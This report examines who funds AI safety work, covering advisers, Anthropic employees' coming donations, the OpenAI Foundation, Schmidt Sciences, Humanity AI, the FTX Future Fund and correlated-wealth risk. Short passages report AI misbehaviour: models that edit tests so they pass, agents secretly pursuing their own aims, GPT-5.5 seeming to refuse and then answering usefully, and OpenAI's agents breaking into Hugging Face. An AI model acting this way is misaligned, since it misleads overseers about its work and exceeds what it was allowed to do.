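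Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects and shapes what they fund. It could presumably build an AI safety programme for a client who wanted one, but Manifund's table includes neither it nor Daffy.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund comes closer to being a route into the field from outside the network. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent funding gaps quickly. It has raised more than $30 million from several donors and made more than 150 grants, with roughly one full-time employee. Zhang's career in finance is only weak evidence of distance from the network, and some of the fund's grants go through Manifund, a platform that many people in the network use. But Coefficient has credited the fund with paying for technical research that Coefficient was slow to support, which is good evidence that the fund judges some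 grants differently.

### How many new donors use advisers

Nobody has published a count of the Anthropic employees who use an adviser. Half of the staff use the match, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), but they may still pick every charity themselves. Even if 20 of the AI safety donors Coefficient was advising in October 2025 had worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than 1 percent of the employees who use the match today.

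Some staff of AI companies delegate their giving. One adviser wrote on the effective altruism forum that such donors had begun asking him to place large gifts to global health, and that he was working on a multi-year allocation of at least $10 million. But in AI safety, Manifund found in July that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been there for years, and that the growing attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new converts.

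Political gifts are a partial exception to the lack of data. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, according to Transformer's analysis of federal records. Several of the candidates were already popular with AI safety advocates, so many of the donors may have been following a recommendation.

Whether Anthropic's staff can meet the advisers' minimum gifts probably depends on when they joined. An early employee with tens of millions of dollars can get personal attention from Coefficient or Longview. A later recruit whose donations and match total $600,000 over five years has $120,000 a year to give, which is below both advisers' minimums. She could still put a lump sum into one of Longview's private funds. Otherwise, her options are EA Funds, Lightcone Commons or choosing recipients herself.

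Longview has also moved away from small donors. It is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to anyone and had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors, because it thinks it does more good by advising major donors. The decision is easy to understand, since the fund averaged less than $2,000 per donor. But it leaves the people with the least time and money to investigate charities with one fewer option, just as thousands of them are about to become able to give.

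### Preparing for the money

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the non-profit SecureBio, began much of the debate in December 2025 when he argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that effective altruists should donate before Anthropic's employees could (Kaufman, 2025). Suppose a charity expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and someone has $200,000 to give it. Splitting the money evenly would give the charity $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. Compared with that, giving it all now would raise this year's budget by 9 percent and lower next year's by only 1 percent. The charity can use the early money to hire people and prepare to spend next year's money well.

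The argument depends on Anthropic's money going to the same charities. One person replied that the listing probably wouldn't help groups that want to pause AI, so a donor who favours them gains nothing by giving early. Others doubted that the money would come. One thought that people who get rich young seldom give much away, and another saw a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would never list. June 2027 had been the most likely date on a prediction market, but the company listed seven months earlier. It is not yet known whether its staff will give generously.

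EA Funds instead argued from the same forecast that AI safety will soon be short of organisations rather than money, because the field has many programmes for training people and few for helping them start organisations. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, yet large funders rarely make grants that small. The argument is partly an appeal for donations to EA Funds' own new fund, but the problem is real, because donors can't give $10 million in 2027 to a group that doesn't exist by then.

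Grantmakers are scarce as well. If the field gives away the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, each of Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers would be responsible for between $31 million and $62 million. His count is probably out of date, because Coefficient Giving had 43 people on AI-focused grant teams by November. But Coefficient still named staff time as its main constraint, and it has responded partly by checking grants less. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. That speed is valuable if powerful AI is close, but it gives colleagues fewer chances to notice a mistake.

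Some of the advice has been about how charities should conduct themselves. Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, urged organisations in February 2026 to expect more media attention and to invest early in honest conduct, Transformer reported. The adviser who places gifts for AI company staff asked charities to stop sending those staff unsolicited emails, since some were getting up to 20 a week from charities and wealth managers. He also told charities to make their work easy to assess and to earn good ratings from evaluators the staff already trust, such as Coefficient and Longview.

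A fundraiser who had raised money from strangers before replied that this amounted to telling newcomers to satisfy the existing gatekeepers and hope to be let through. She also noted that the adviser's recommendations included his own business. He conceded that his argument was convenient for him and did not solve the problem of access. He is probably right about the emails, because a donor who gets 20 pitches a week will stop reading them. But if every charity follows his advice, the evaluators' opinions will determine even which groups donors meet.

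### Whether new donors should defer to the same evaluators

EA Funds makes the best practical case for deferring. A full-time team sees thousands of applications and learns how earlier grants turned out, while a donor giving alone mostly hears about organisations with good publicity, which tend to need the money least. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one part of the technology industry have had little time to understand other problems.

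EA Funds acknowledges that some well-connected donors could do better than a fund. Many Anthropic employees fit that description for technical research grants, since they do similar work themselves. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be enthusiastic if they used their money to improve their own industry, where they are the experts. They have no such advantage in judging a lobbying campaign in Brussels or a plan to prevent pandemics.

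Donors who defer to the same adviser all make the same mistakes. Suppose five donors each consider a group. An experienced adviser wrongly rejects 20 percent of good groups and accepts 10 percent of poor ones, while a novice rejects 40 percent of good groups and accepts 30 percent of poor ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for many other values.

| | All five follow one adviser | They split between two advisers who judge separately | Five novices judge separately |
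|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good group gets nothing | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Chance that a poor group gets something | 10% | 19% | 83% |
| Average share of donors who fund a good group | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Average share of donors who fund a poor group | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Adding a second adviser cuts the risk of shutting out a good group by four-fifths and leaves the average quality of the grants unchanged. It also makes it more likely that a poor group will find a willing funder. For most research, that mistake only wastes some money, but it matters more for a project that could do harm, such as a clumsy political campaign. Five novices almost never miss a good group, but they spend far more on bad ones. New donors therefore have good reason to use experts, but not all the same ones.

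The figures in the two-adviser column hold only if the advisers make their mistakes independently. If they always agree, a good group again has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing. The real advisers overlap a good deal. Lundin led AI grantmaking at Astralis before he took over EA Funds' AI fund, and he is also one of the 15 confirmed evaluators at Lightcone Commons. The other evaluators include Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund and advises its successor, as well as Scott Alexander, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who have all been recommenders for SFF.

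These funds also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round in 2026, providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons. This makes Moskovitz's giving more varied, since people outside Coefficient now help choose some of his grants. The effect on applicants is more mixed, because largely separate evaluators used to guide the two men's giving, and a group that SFF's panel dislikes can now lose its chance at some of both men's money.

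People who have worked together are likely to trust the same references and to have heard the same doubts about an applicant. They don't have to agree, and MIRI's leaders disagree with much of what Coefficient funds. The post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* raised a similar concern about global health in July 2026, warning that the movement's two largest organisations were not independent and that the $1 billion did nothing to reduce the concentration of power. The adviser who discouraged cold emails also thinks that two organisations like Coefficient would be better than one twice the size. According to Pollard, Berger said at a public discussion, also in July 2026, that there was plenty of room for other approaches and that he did not expect Coefficient to become overwhelmingly dominant.

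Advisers may also hesitate to recommend groups that their clients would dislike. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. To try to remove one source of suspicion, Coefficient and Good Ventures said in October 2026 that by default they would donate their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit, a spokesperson told the New York Times.

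Those steps deal with the adviser's own wealth but not with its clients'. If Anthropic's employees become an important source of money for Coefficient or Longview, staff there will know that proposing to fund a campaign against Anthropic's main work is likely to annoy the donors they are trying to attract. This could affect the shortlist even if staff are honest, because with many good groups to choose from, they could recommend the ones a client is likely to approve.

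## Donors with weaker ties: Jed McCaleb, Eric Schmidt, the OpenAI Foundation and the Humanity AI coalition

Some large funders can choose AI projects without advice from Coefficient or Longview because they have their own grantmaking staff. They include the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the OpenAI Foundation and the ten American foundations in a coalition called Humanity AI. None of the four is known for using the effective altruist label. If the five tests place them as deep in the network as Tallinn or the Amodeis, the tests are too loose to be useful.

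### How much of the money is for AI safety

| Funder | Headline figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| McCaleb's Navigation Fund | $20m a year | Its target for several causes, including AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | Over $10m | 27 AI safety research projects, announced in February 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130m | "AI resilience" grants in preparation in June 2026, from pandemic detection to children's use of AI |
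| Humanity AI | $500m over five years | AI's effects on democracy, education, work, the arts and security |

Schmidt's figure is the smallest, but it is entirely for AI safety research, while the other three include other work. Even if all $20 million of McCaleb's yearly target went to AI safety, it would be only 2 percent of what Coefficient expects to spend on the field in 2026.

### Jed McCaleb

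McCaleb started the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and later co-founded the payment networks Ripple and Stellar. He was an early donor to MIRI and helped fund some of SFF's earlier rounds, so he and Tallinn have taken advice from the same recommenders. He set up the Navigation Fund, a private foundation, in November 2023.

The EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* gives a target of $20 million a year for all causes, but it also cites a promise in a job announcement of $20 million a year for AI safety alone. The all-causes target is more likely to be correct, because the fund started with several causes. If AI received a third of that, it would get about $7 million a year.

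The fund's choice of causes resembles Coefficient's. Its first list included safe AI, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, a combination few other foundations would have chosen. Open Philanthropy had funded all three before it ended its criminal justice programme in 2021. Granted AI's *Navigation Fund*, a listing that may be out of date, describes the AI grants as support for technical safety research and for policies on developing AI safely, which is close to what Coefficient means by safety.

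The staff have mixed backgrounds. David Coman-Hidy, one of the fund's first leaders, used to run The Humane League, an animal charity that Open Philanthropy supported for years. The biologist Seemay Chou and the neuroscientist Randy O'Reilly also helped launch the fund. McCaleb's other large foundation, the Astera Institute, has paid for research into building human-level AI modelled on the brain. Tallinn would presumably want that work stopped if it came close to succeeding, so McCaleb doesn't share all the views of his co-funders.

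McCaleb's own staff can reject a group that Coefficient likes or fund one that Coefficient turned down, which gives applicants a second chance. But his staff and Coefficient seem to start from much the same list of problems, and McCaleb has relied on the network's evaluators before. Of the four funders, he has the closest ties to effective altruism.

### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt Sciences funds research in several fields, including astronomy and climate. Its announcement *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) described AI safety as essential but underfunded and said the first 27 projects would develop technical methods for testing AI systems. The average grant was about $370,000, enough for a professor to employ a few researchers for a year or two. When the programme began, the computer scientist Mark Greaves led the institute that houses it. He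 had previously managed research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and worked for the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

In its next call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and between $1 million and $5 million for larger ones, each lasting one to three years. Two of the largest awards would equal the first programme's total funding. Applications closed in May 2026.

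The call also leaves little doubt that Schmidt is funding work on catastrophic risk. According to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, the call's first aim is to explain why models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or in long interactions, despite developers' safety measures. For example, a model trained to fix software and rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to make them pass by any available means. This looks the same as fixing the software until the model gets a chance to edit the tests. The worry is that a similar mistake in a more powerful system could go unnoticed until people can no longer correct it. Coefficient and MIRI are concerned about the same problem.

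A separate call in 2026 covered the risks that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists the partners as Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, a British government research agency and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and gives the maximum grant as $1 million. Only the Cooperative AI Foundation has roots in effective altruism.

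Schmidt also contributes to the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI follow human intentions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched it in July 2025 and has since announced 60 grants and total funding of £27 million. Other backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. When Schmidt Sciences joined, it named four computer scientists as advisers to guide the project's strategy. Schmidt had already funded research by two of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Yoshua Bengio, so advisers and grantees overlap in academic funding too.

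Schmidt shares some recipients with Coefficient, including FAR.AI and LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which also started with money from Tallinn and FLI. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* appeared on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board. That will have brought Schmidt some applicants from inside the network, but it doesn't show that anyone there influenced the decisions.

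Schmidt probably adds more independent judgement on catastrophic risk than the other three. His programme funds work on the field's central technical problem, its staff came from science and government, and researchers anywhere can answer an open call without first having to persuade anyone at Longview. The programme's main limitation is that campaigns for new laws, or small groups that want to investigate AI companies, have no obvious way to apply. Schmidt also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, so some of his wealth comes from a company that his grantees study.

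### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and it has owned about a quarter of the company since a restructuring in October 2025. At the end of 2025 its holdings were worth $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The total is about $55 billion more than the Anthropic cofounders' pledge at the listing price.

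Very little of this wealth reached other organisations at first. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That December it announced $40.5 million for community groups, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). If the $41 million includes those grants, almost none of the foundation's 2025 giving went to AI safety.

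Its giving has since grown quickly. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), board chair Bret Taylor promised at least $1 billion within a year. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The approved grants are still only 0.6 percent of its holdings. A private foundation of that size would have to spend roughly $8 billion a year, but the rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it has a different legal status.

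Much of the $1 billion is for other purposes. The foundation has announced $100 million for life sciences and an initial $250 million for jobs and the economy. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces another $50 million for 163 local non-profits that help people find housing, run arts programmes or report local news. That leaves enough for the $250 million that Manifund expects the foundation to give to AI safety in 2026, but doesn't show that it will give that much.

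Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme closest to AI safety, which he calls AI resilience. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI to do what people intend. He now considers alignment one part of a larger task. The programme covers biosecurity, computer security, AI's effects on young people, and "model safety", which is about whether AI systems are truthful, reliable and under human control. Only the model safety work is AI safety in the narrow sense, although biosecurity and computer security also reduce the harm that misused AI could do.

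#### Its links to the network

OpenAI has more history with effective altruism than its present leadership suggests. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky sat on its board until 2021. Later that year, OpenAI appointed Helen Toner to its board (OpenAI, 2021). She worked at a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. She left after the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, is the only director involved who remains on the board.

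For nearly three years after that, the board had no director with such close ties. Its members included a former head of the National Security Agency, a former head of the Gates Foundation and a financier. That changed on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He is Karnofsky's former housemate and a former adviser to Open Philanthropy. If personal ties were the only test, the OpenAI Foundation would now count as part of the network because of one director.

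The OpenAI Foundation's staff have ties too. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences programme and not the AI safety work, came from Coefficient, where he oversaw more than $500 million of grants. *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the foundation's advertisement for the AI safety programme's founding grantmaker, calls for someone who ranks opportunities by "impact, tractability, and neglectedness", which are almost exactly the three criteria effective altruists use to compare causes. For now, the officer would report to Lennart Heim, who previously worked on AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at RAND, both of which Coefficient has funded.

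The advertisement is for someone with at least three years' experience in AI safety, preferably with grantmaking experience and existing contacts at safety organisations. Few people fit that description without having worked for, or taken money from, someone in the network. So even if the foundation's money is entirely separate, it could hire a grantmaker whom Coefficient's staff know well.

#### Its links to OpenAI

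However, the board makes the final decisions, and most of its members also help run OpenAI. Inside Philanthropy found that every director of the foundation except Kolter had a vote on the company's board in June 2026. Christiano has since joined Kolter as a non-voting observer there. Altman is both a director of the foundation and the company's chief executive. Coefficient is therefore unlikely to be able to dictate the foundation's grants, but the overlap with OpenAI creates a different problem for groups that test or criticise the company's models.

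SecureBio is the best example so far. The OpenAI Foundation gave it $17.2 million to expand a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's separate AI team tests whether models, including OpenAI's, could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio wrote that the grant would not influence what it says about any company's models and that the foundation agreed with this principle.

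There is some evidence that it meant this. In April 2026, while the grant was still under consideration, SecureBio's AI team published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team reported that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave an answer that was nearly as useful. A group trying to please its prospective funder could easily have softened or delayed that finding. But one honest report doesn't rule out SecureBio gradually becoming less willing to criticize OpenAI over several years, especially if it comes to depend on the foundation for renewals.

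SecureBio also shows why counting shared recipients can mislead. Both the foundation and Coefficient have funded it, but Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a grant of $37,000, for a study of how well experts do on SecureBio's virology test. The foundation's grant was more than 460 times as large and paid for different work.

The OpenAI Foundation could become the largest donor on catastrophic risk that judges grants separately from Coefficient. It can afford to fund almost any group that Coefficient rejects, but it hasn't yet shown that it will. Its biggest publicly known grant on catastrophic risk is for detecting pandemics, and the person meant to build its model safety programme would still have to bring every recommendation to directors with duties to OpenAI.

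### Humanity AI

The NonProfit Times' *10 Funders, $500 Million Targeting AI and Humanity* lists the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations, Mozilla and Omidyar Network among Humanity AI's members. Most of these institutions were funding the arts, journalism or civil rights long before effective altruism existed.

The Humanity AI coalition started in October 2025 and wants to weaken AI companies' control over how the technology develops, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said in a statement quoted by AP that "the stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". Palfrey is a legal scholar who once ran Harvard's centre for research on the internet and society. Buterin also worries about concentrated power, but Humanity AI is more concerned with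 workers, students and voters whom AI is already affecting.

Its grants fit that description. In May 2026, the coalition announced more than $18 million in grants, including $8 million for its first recipients and $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title lists $500,000 each for the Pulitzer Center, to help journalists report on AI; for Student Defense, to advise colleges on using it; and for TechEquity, to hold technology companies accountable for their economic effects. Another $3 million will support a project on "AI civics" led by the research institute Data & Society.

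None of those projects is meant to stop an AI system from escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. They could reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, because better reporting and public oversight would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous mistake. The MacArthur Foundation also lists security among the members' interests, and $500,000 went to the Partnership on AI, where companies and civil society groups work out shared practices. But a research group that studies deceptive AI models would be unwise to count on much of the $500 million.

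The coalition is therefore the most independent of the four and adds the least to work on catastrophic risk. Its members would probably not regard that as a failing, since they chose different problems, ones that many of them would say the AI safety field has paid too little attention to. The difference causes confusion only when someone counts the $500 million as "AI safety" funding because both kinds of funder talk about making AI safe or beneficial.

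### Whether the five tests can tell these donors apart

| Test | McCaleb | Schmidt | OpenAI Foundation | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Doesn't use the label | Doesn't use the label | Doesn't use the label, but borrows the criteria | Doesn't use the label |
| Closest personal tie | A leader of his fund ran a charity that Open Philanthropy supported | Invested in Anthropic alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz | Christiano is on the board | None prominent |
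| Who chooses the grants | His foundations' staff, and previously SFF's recommenders | Its own science staff | A board that mostly overlaps with OpenAI's | Established foundations |
| A recipient shared with Coefficient | MIRI | FAR.AI | SecureBio | None prominent |
| Source of wealth | Cryptocurrency | Google | OpenAI | Mostly older fortunes |

Three of the four donors would count as part of the network if one positive answer were enough. The personal ties test is especially loose. D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer when Moskovitz worked there, and with enough effort someone could find a similar connection for most rich people in Silicon Valley.

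Shared projects are not much better as evidence of ties to effective altruism. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a research fund whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Tallinn. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including the California Institute of Technology and Apollo Research, a Coefficient grantee that is developing ways to detect AI agents secretly pursuing their own aims. Packard, a member of Humanity AI, is backing the same grants as Tallinn, one of the effective altruist network's best-known donors, but that does not show that Packard has joined the network.

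Asking who chooses the grants separates the donors much better than the other tests do. Tallinn leaves the choices in his fund's Main Track largely to prominent rationalists and people from effective altruist organisations. Schmidt chooses grants through a science foundation, Humanity AI through institutions with their own staff and priorities, and the OpenAI Foundation through OpenAI's directors. McCaleb, who has used SFF's recommenders and also hired his own team, seems to fall between Tallinn and Schmidt. The other tests are most useful when they help show who chooses the grants, for instance by revealing where a grantmaker worked before.

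These differences matter most to a group that Coefficient has turned down. A university lab with an unusual idea for detecting deception in AI models can apply to Schmidt, and possibly to the OpenAI Foundation once it has hired its grantmaker. A union that wants a say in how employers use AI could make a good case to Humanity AI. A campaign to halt the development of more powerful models is much less likely to get money from any of the three. Schmidt's programme pays for technical research, the OpenAI Foundation's endowment consists of shares in a company the campaign wants to stop, and Humanity AI's first grants went to other subjects. The campaign would probably do better with SFF or FLI.

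## Whether several donors are several independent sources of money

When a research group has grants from both Coefficient and SFF, different people decide on each grant. But most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and most of SFF's from Tallinn, and both men bought Anthropic shares in 2021. If those shares still pay for both men's giving, the two sources of money are correlated, and a collapse in the share price could make both funders cut back in the same year.

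### Who holds Anthropic shares

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling them, according to their spokesman, Mike Levine, in a New York Times article reposted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Levine declined to name the non-profit. The shares would be worth billions of dollars today.

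Kevin Bass, a critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, wrote on X that Good Ventures holds the shares (Bass 2026). He also wrote that they make up most of its portfolio and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. That 15-fold growth is plausible, because investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1 trillion in its last private sale of shares, a 16-fold rise. But this doesn't show who owns the shares, and Levine still would not say two months after Bass's post.

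The transfer means the couple don't get richer when Anthropic's value rises, but their grants may still depend on its share price. They would if the non-profit is Good Ventures or another AI safety funder, which would have less to give after a crash, but not if it is a malaria charity. Coefficient and Good Ventures later promised to donate their AI shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, but that doesn't show what happened to the 2025 transfer.

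Tallinn has said that the amount he gives rises and falls with his net worth. He described his policy, roughly, as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and said that Moskovitz and FLI had in practice followed similar policies. He also said that crypto prices and a shortage of cash had limited SFF's grants.

| Donor | Main source of wealth | Known exposure to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
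| Moskovitz and Tuna | Meta shares | Former shares now in an undisclosed non-profit |
| Tallinn | Cryptocurrency and start-ups | Large direct stake |
| Anthropic's cofounders and employees | Anthropic shares | Almost all their wealth |
| Schmidt | Google shares | Invested in 2021; present stake unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares | None direct, but it owns a quarter of a close rival |
| FLI and the Lightcone Foundation | What remains of Buterin's gift | None documented |

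The OpenAI Foundation belongs on this list because investors tend to buy and sell AI companies together. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described Anthropic as a widely used proxy for AI shares. Bad news about demand for AI would probably reduce the value of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's share price kept falling after its listing, to a low of $75.61 on 24 November, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. That was 32 percent below the opening price five days earlier, enough to cut the employees' charitable pool by $29 billion.

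### What an 80 percent fall would do

Suppose four donors each have $1 billion and give 5 percent of it to AI safety every year, so the field receives $200 million a year. AI companies then lose 80 percent of their value, and the donors keep giving 5 percent of what they have left. In the first two columns below, only one donor owns AI shares, and the others made their money in supermarkets, medicines and office buildings. In the last column, all four own AI shares.

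| | Separate wealth, other assets hold their value | Separate wealth, other assets fall 30% | All four own AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First donor's giving | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Other three donors' giving | $150m | $105m | $30m |
| Total | $160m | $115m | $40m |
| Fall in the field's income | 20% | 43% | 80% |

With separate wealth, the first donor's grantees have three other places to apply. With shared wealth, all four donors are cutting at once.

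Separate wealth makes a very large loss much less likely, but it does not lower the average loss. If each fortune has a 10 percent chance of falling 80 percent in any year, the field should expect to lose 8 percent of its income whether the fortunes are linked or not. If all four depend on one asset, there is a 10 percent chance that the field loses 80 percent of its income. If they are independent, that chance is one in 10,000, although the chance that at least one fortune falls that far rises to 34 percent. A research group can usually survive losing one donor, so most groups would prefer independent donors.

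The middle column is there because different assets often fall together, as those of AI safety's donors did in 2022. Most of Moskovitz's wealth was in Meta, whose shares fell 64 percent that year, according to Longterm Wiki. Ether lost about two-thirds of its value, which reduced Tallinn's pledge, and FTX collapsed in November. Social media and cryptocurrency are largely separate businesses, but investors had paid high prices for both while interest rates were low. Meta has since become one of the biggest spenders on AI, so its shares may protect against an AI crash even less than they did against the crypto crash.

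The real field is not yet close to the last column. The table starts from Manifund's forecast for 2026, which includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. It adds two of the earlier scenarios for Anthropic's employees, which both assume that 15 percent of their payments go to AI safety. It then cuts all the AI companies' money by 80 percent.

| | Total | From AI company shares | Fall in income after an 80% crash |
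|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's forecast for 2026 | $1.85bn | 14% | 11% |
| Plus employees who pay out 5% of their pool | $2.35bn | 32% | 26% |
| Plus employees who pay out 20% of their pool | $3.85bn | 58% | 47% |

These figures leave out Tallinn's stake and any effect on Meta, so they are probably too low. Even so, the crash in the last row would leave the field with about $2 billion, more than Manifund expects it to receive this year. The crash would do damage if grantees had already hired staff and signed leases on the assumption that $3.85 billion would arrive every year.

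Donors can weaken the link between their giving and AI share prices by selling their shares. Once the sponsor of a donor-advised fund has sold an employee's shares and put the proceeds into bonds, an AI crash no longer affects that gift. The money most at risk is in shares that donors have promised but not yet given or sold, which include nearly all of the cofounders' pledge. Funders can also pay several years of a grant in advance, and grantees can build reserves, though many donors dislike giving to a charity that already has a lot saved.

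Tallinn defends correlated wealth by saying that his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth the most. If AI disappoints, the donors will be poorer but the danger will be smaller too. This argument holds if disappointing progress causes the crash, but share prices can also collapse because of a price war or high interest rates, neither of which makes the models safer. After a serious accident caused by an AI system, investors might panic and sell just when governments most needed independent experts. And if Tallinn and FLI won the halt to new training that they want, Anthropic's shares would probably collapse, along with much of the money for checking that companies obeyed the halt.

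### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost one large donor from inside the effective altruist network, the FTX Future Fund, which for a few months was the field's second very large funder. It opened in February 2022 with Bankman-Fried's money and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had come from Open Philanthropy, and William MacAskill was an adviser. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term problems.

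FTX ran out of money in early November. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November, the day before the company filed for bankruptcy, and warned that they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised. Transformer says the collapse harmed non-profits that had relied on those promises.

Some of the groups that had already been paid were also in trouble. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up an insolvent company recover gifts it made in roughly the two years before it failed, because the company received nothing of equal value in return. This applies even to charities that knew nothing about any fraud. A group that had spent a $500,000 grant on salaries could still have to repay it. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million.

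Open Philanthropy, the other large funder, paused most of its new commitments to long-term causes that same week. It was reconsidering how good a proposal had to be to get funded, because it had more applicants and the fortune behind it had shrunk. Two funders with separate staff and separate sources of wealth had stopped making most new grants of this kind within days of each other.

Fraud ruined the Future Fund even though FTX had made good investments. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake for $884 million in 2024, Fortune reported. The money went to repay FTX's customers, who had the first claim, so the Future Fund's grantees received none of it.

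The main reason to expect Anthropic's donors to be more reliable than FTX's Future Fund is that Anthropic sells a product and has billions of dollars in revenue, and nobody has shown that it took customers' money. Jeff Kaufman, who started the debate about giving before Anthropic's employees do, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. The Future Fund also depended on one man, while thousands of Anthropic employees are unlikely to all stop giving at once for personal reasons.

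The comparison holds better for money that has not arrived. A grantee that hires ten people because it expects a gift from a cofounder in 2028 is in much the same position as one that hired because of a Future Fund promise. Even without fraud, the cofounders could withdraw their pledge, or a crash could wipe out most of its value. Groups do seem to have learned from 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists now know not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a charity funded by ten Anthropic employees would still rely heavily on the value of one company.

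FTX also damaged the reputations of its grantees, including those that never had to repay anything. A serious accident involving an Anthropic model would likewise embarrass every safety group that had accepted money from the company's employees, even if Anthropic stayed solvent.

### When AI wealth pays for judging AI companies

Correlated wealth also gives donors a financial interest in what their grantees find. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control and that had received $36 million from Coefficient. Stan fears that this kind of outside scrutiny will depend on AI companies' stock market listings.

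Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that AI companies pay for outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. A reviewer could meet that condition by owning no shares and still depend on donations from people who own many. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers.

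Some groups have rules about such gifts, but these vary widely. Most of the examples below come from Transformer, whose publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, is also in the table.

| Group | Money from AI companies | Money from people who work there |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions; says it is usually stricter in practice |
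| Tarbell | Refuses companies that build or deploy the most advanced AI | Refuses for now |
| Astralis | Refuses the major companies | Refuses |
| FLI | Refuses companies trying to build human-level AI | No rule reported |
| Epoch AI | Accepts | No rule reported |
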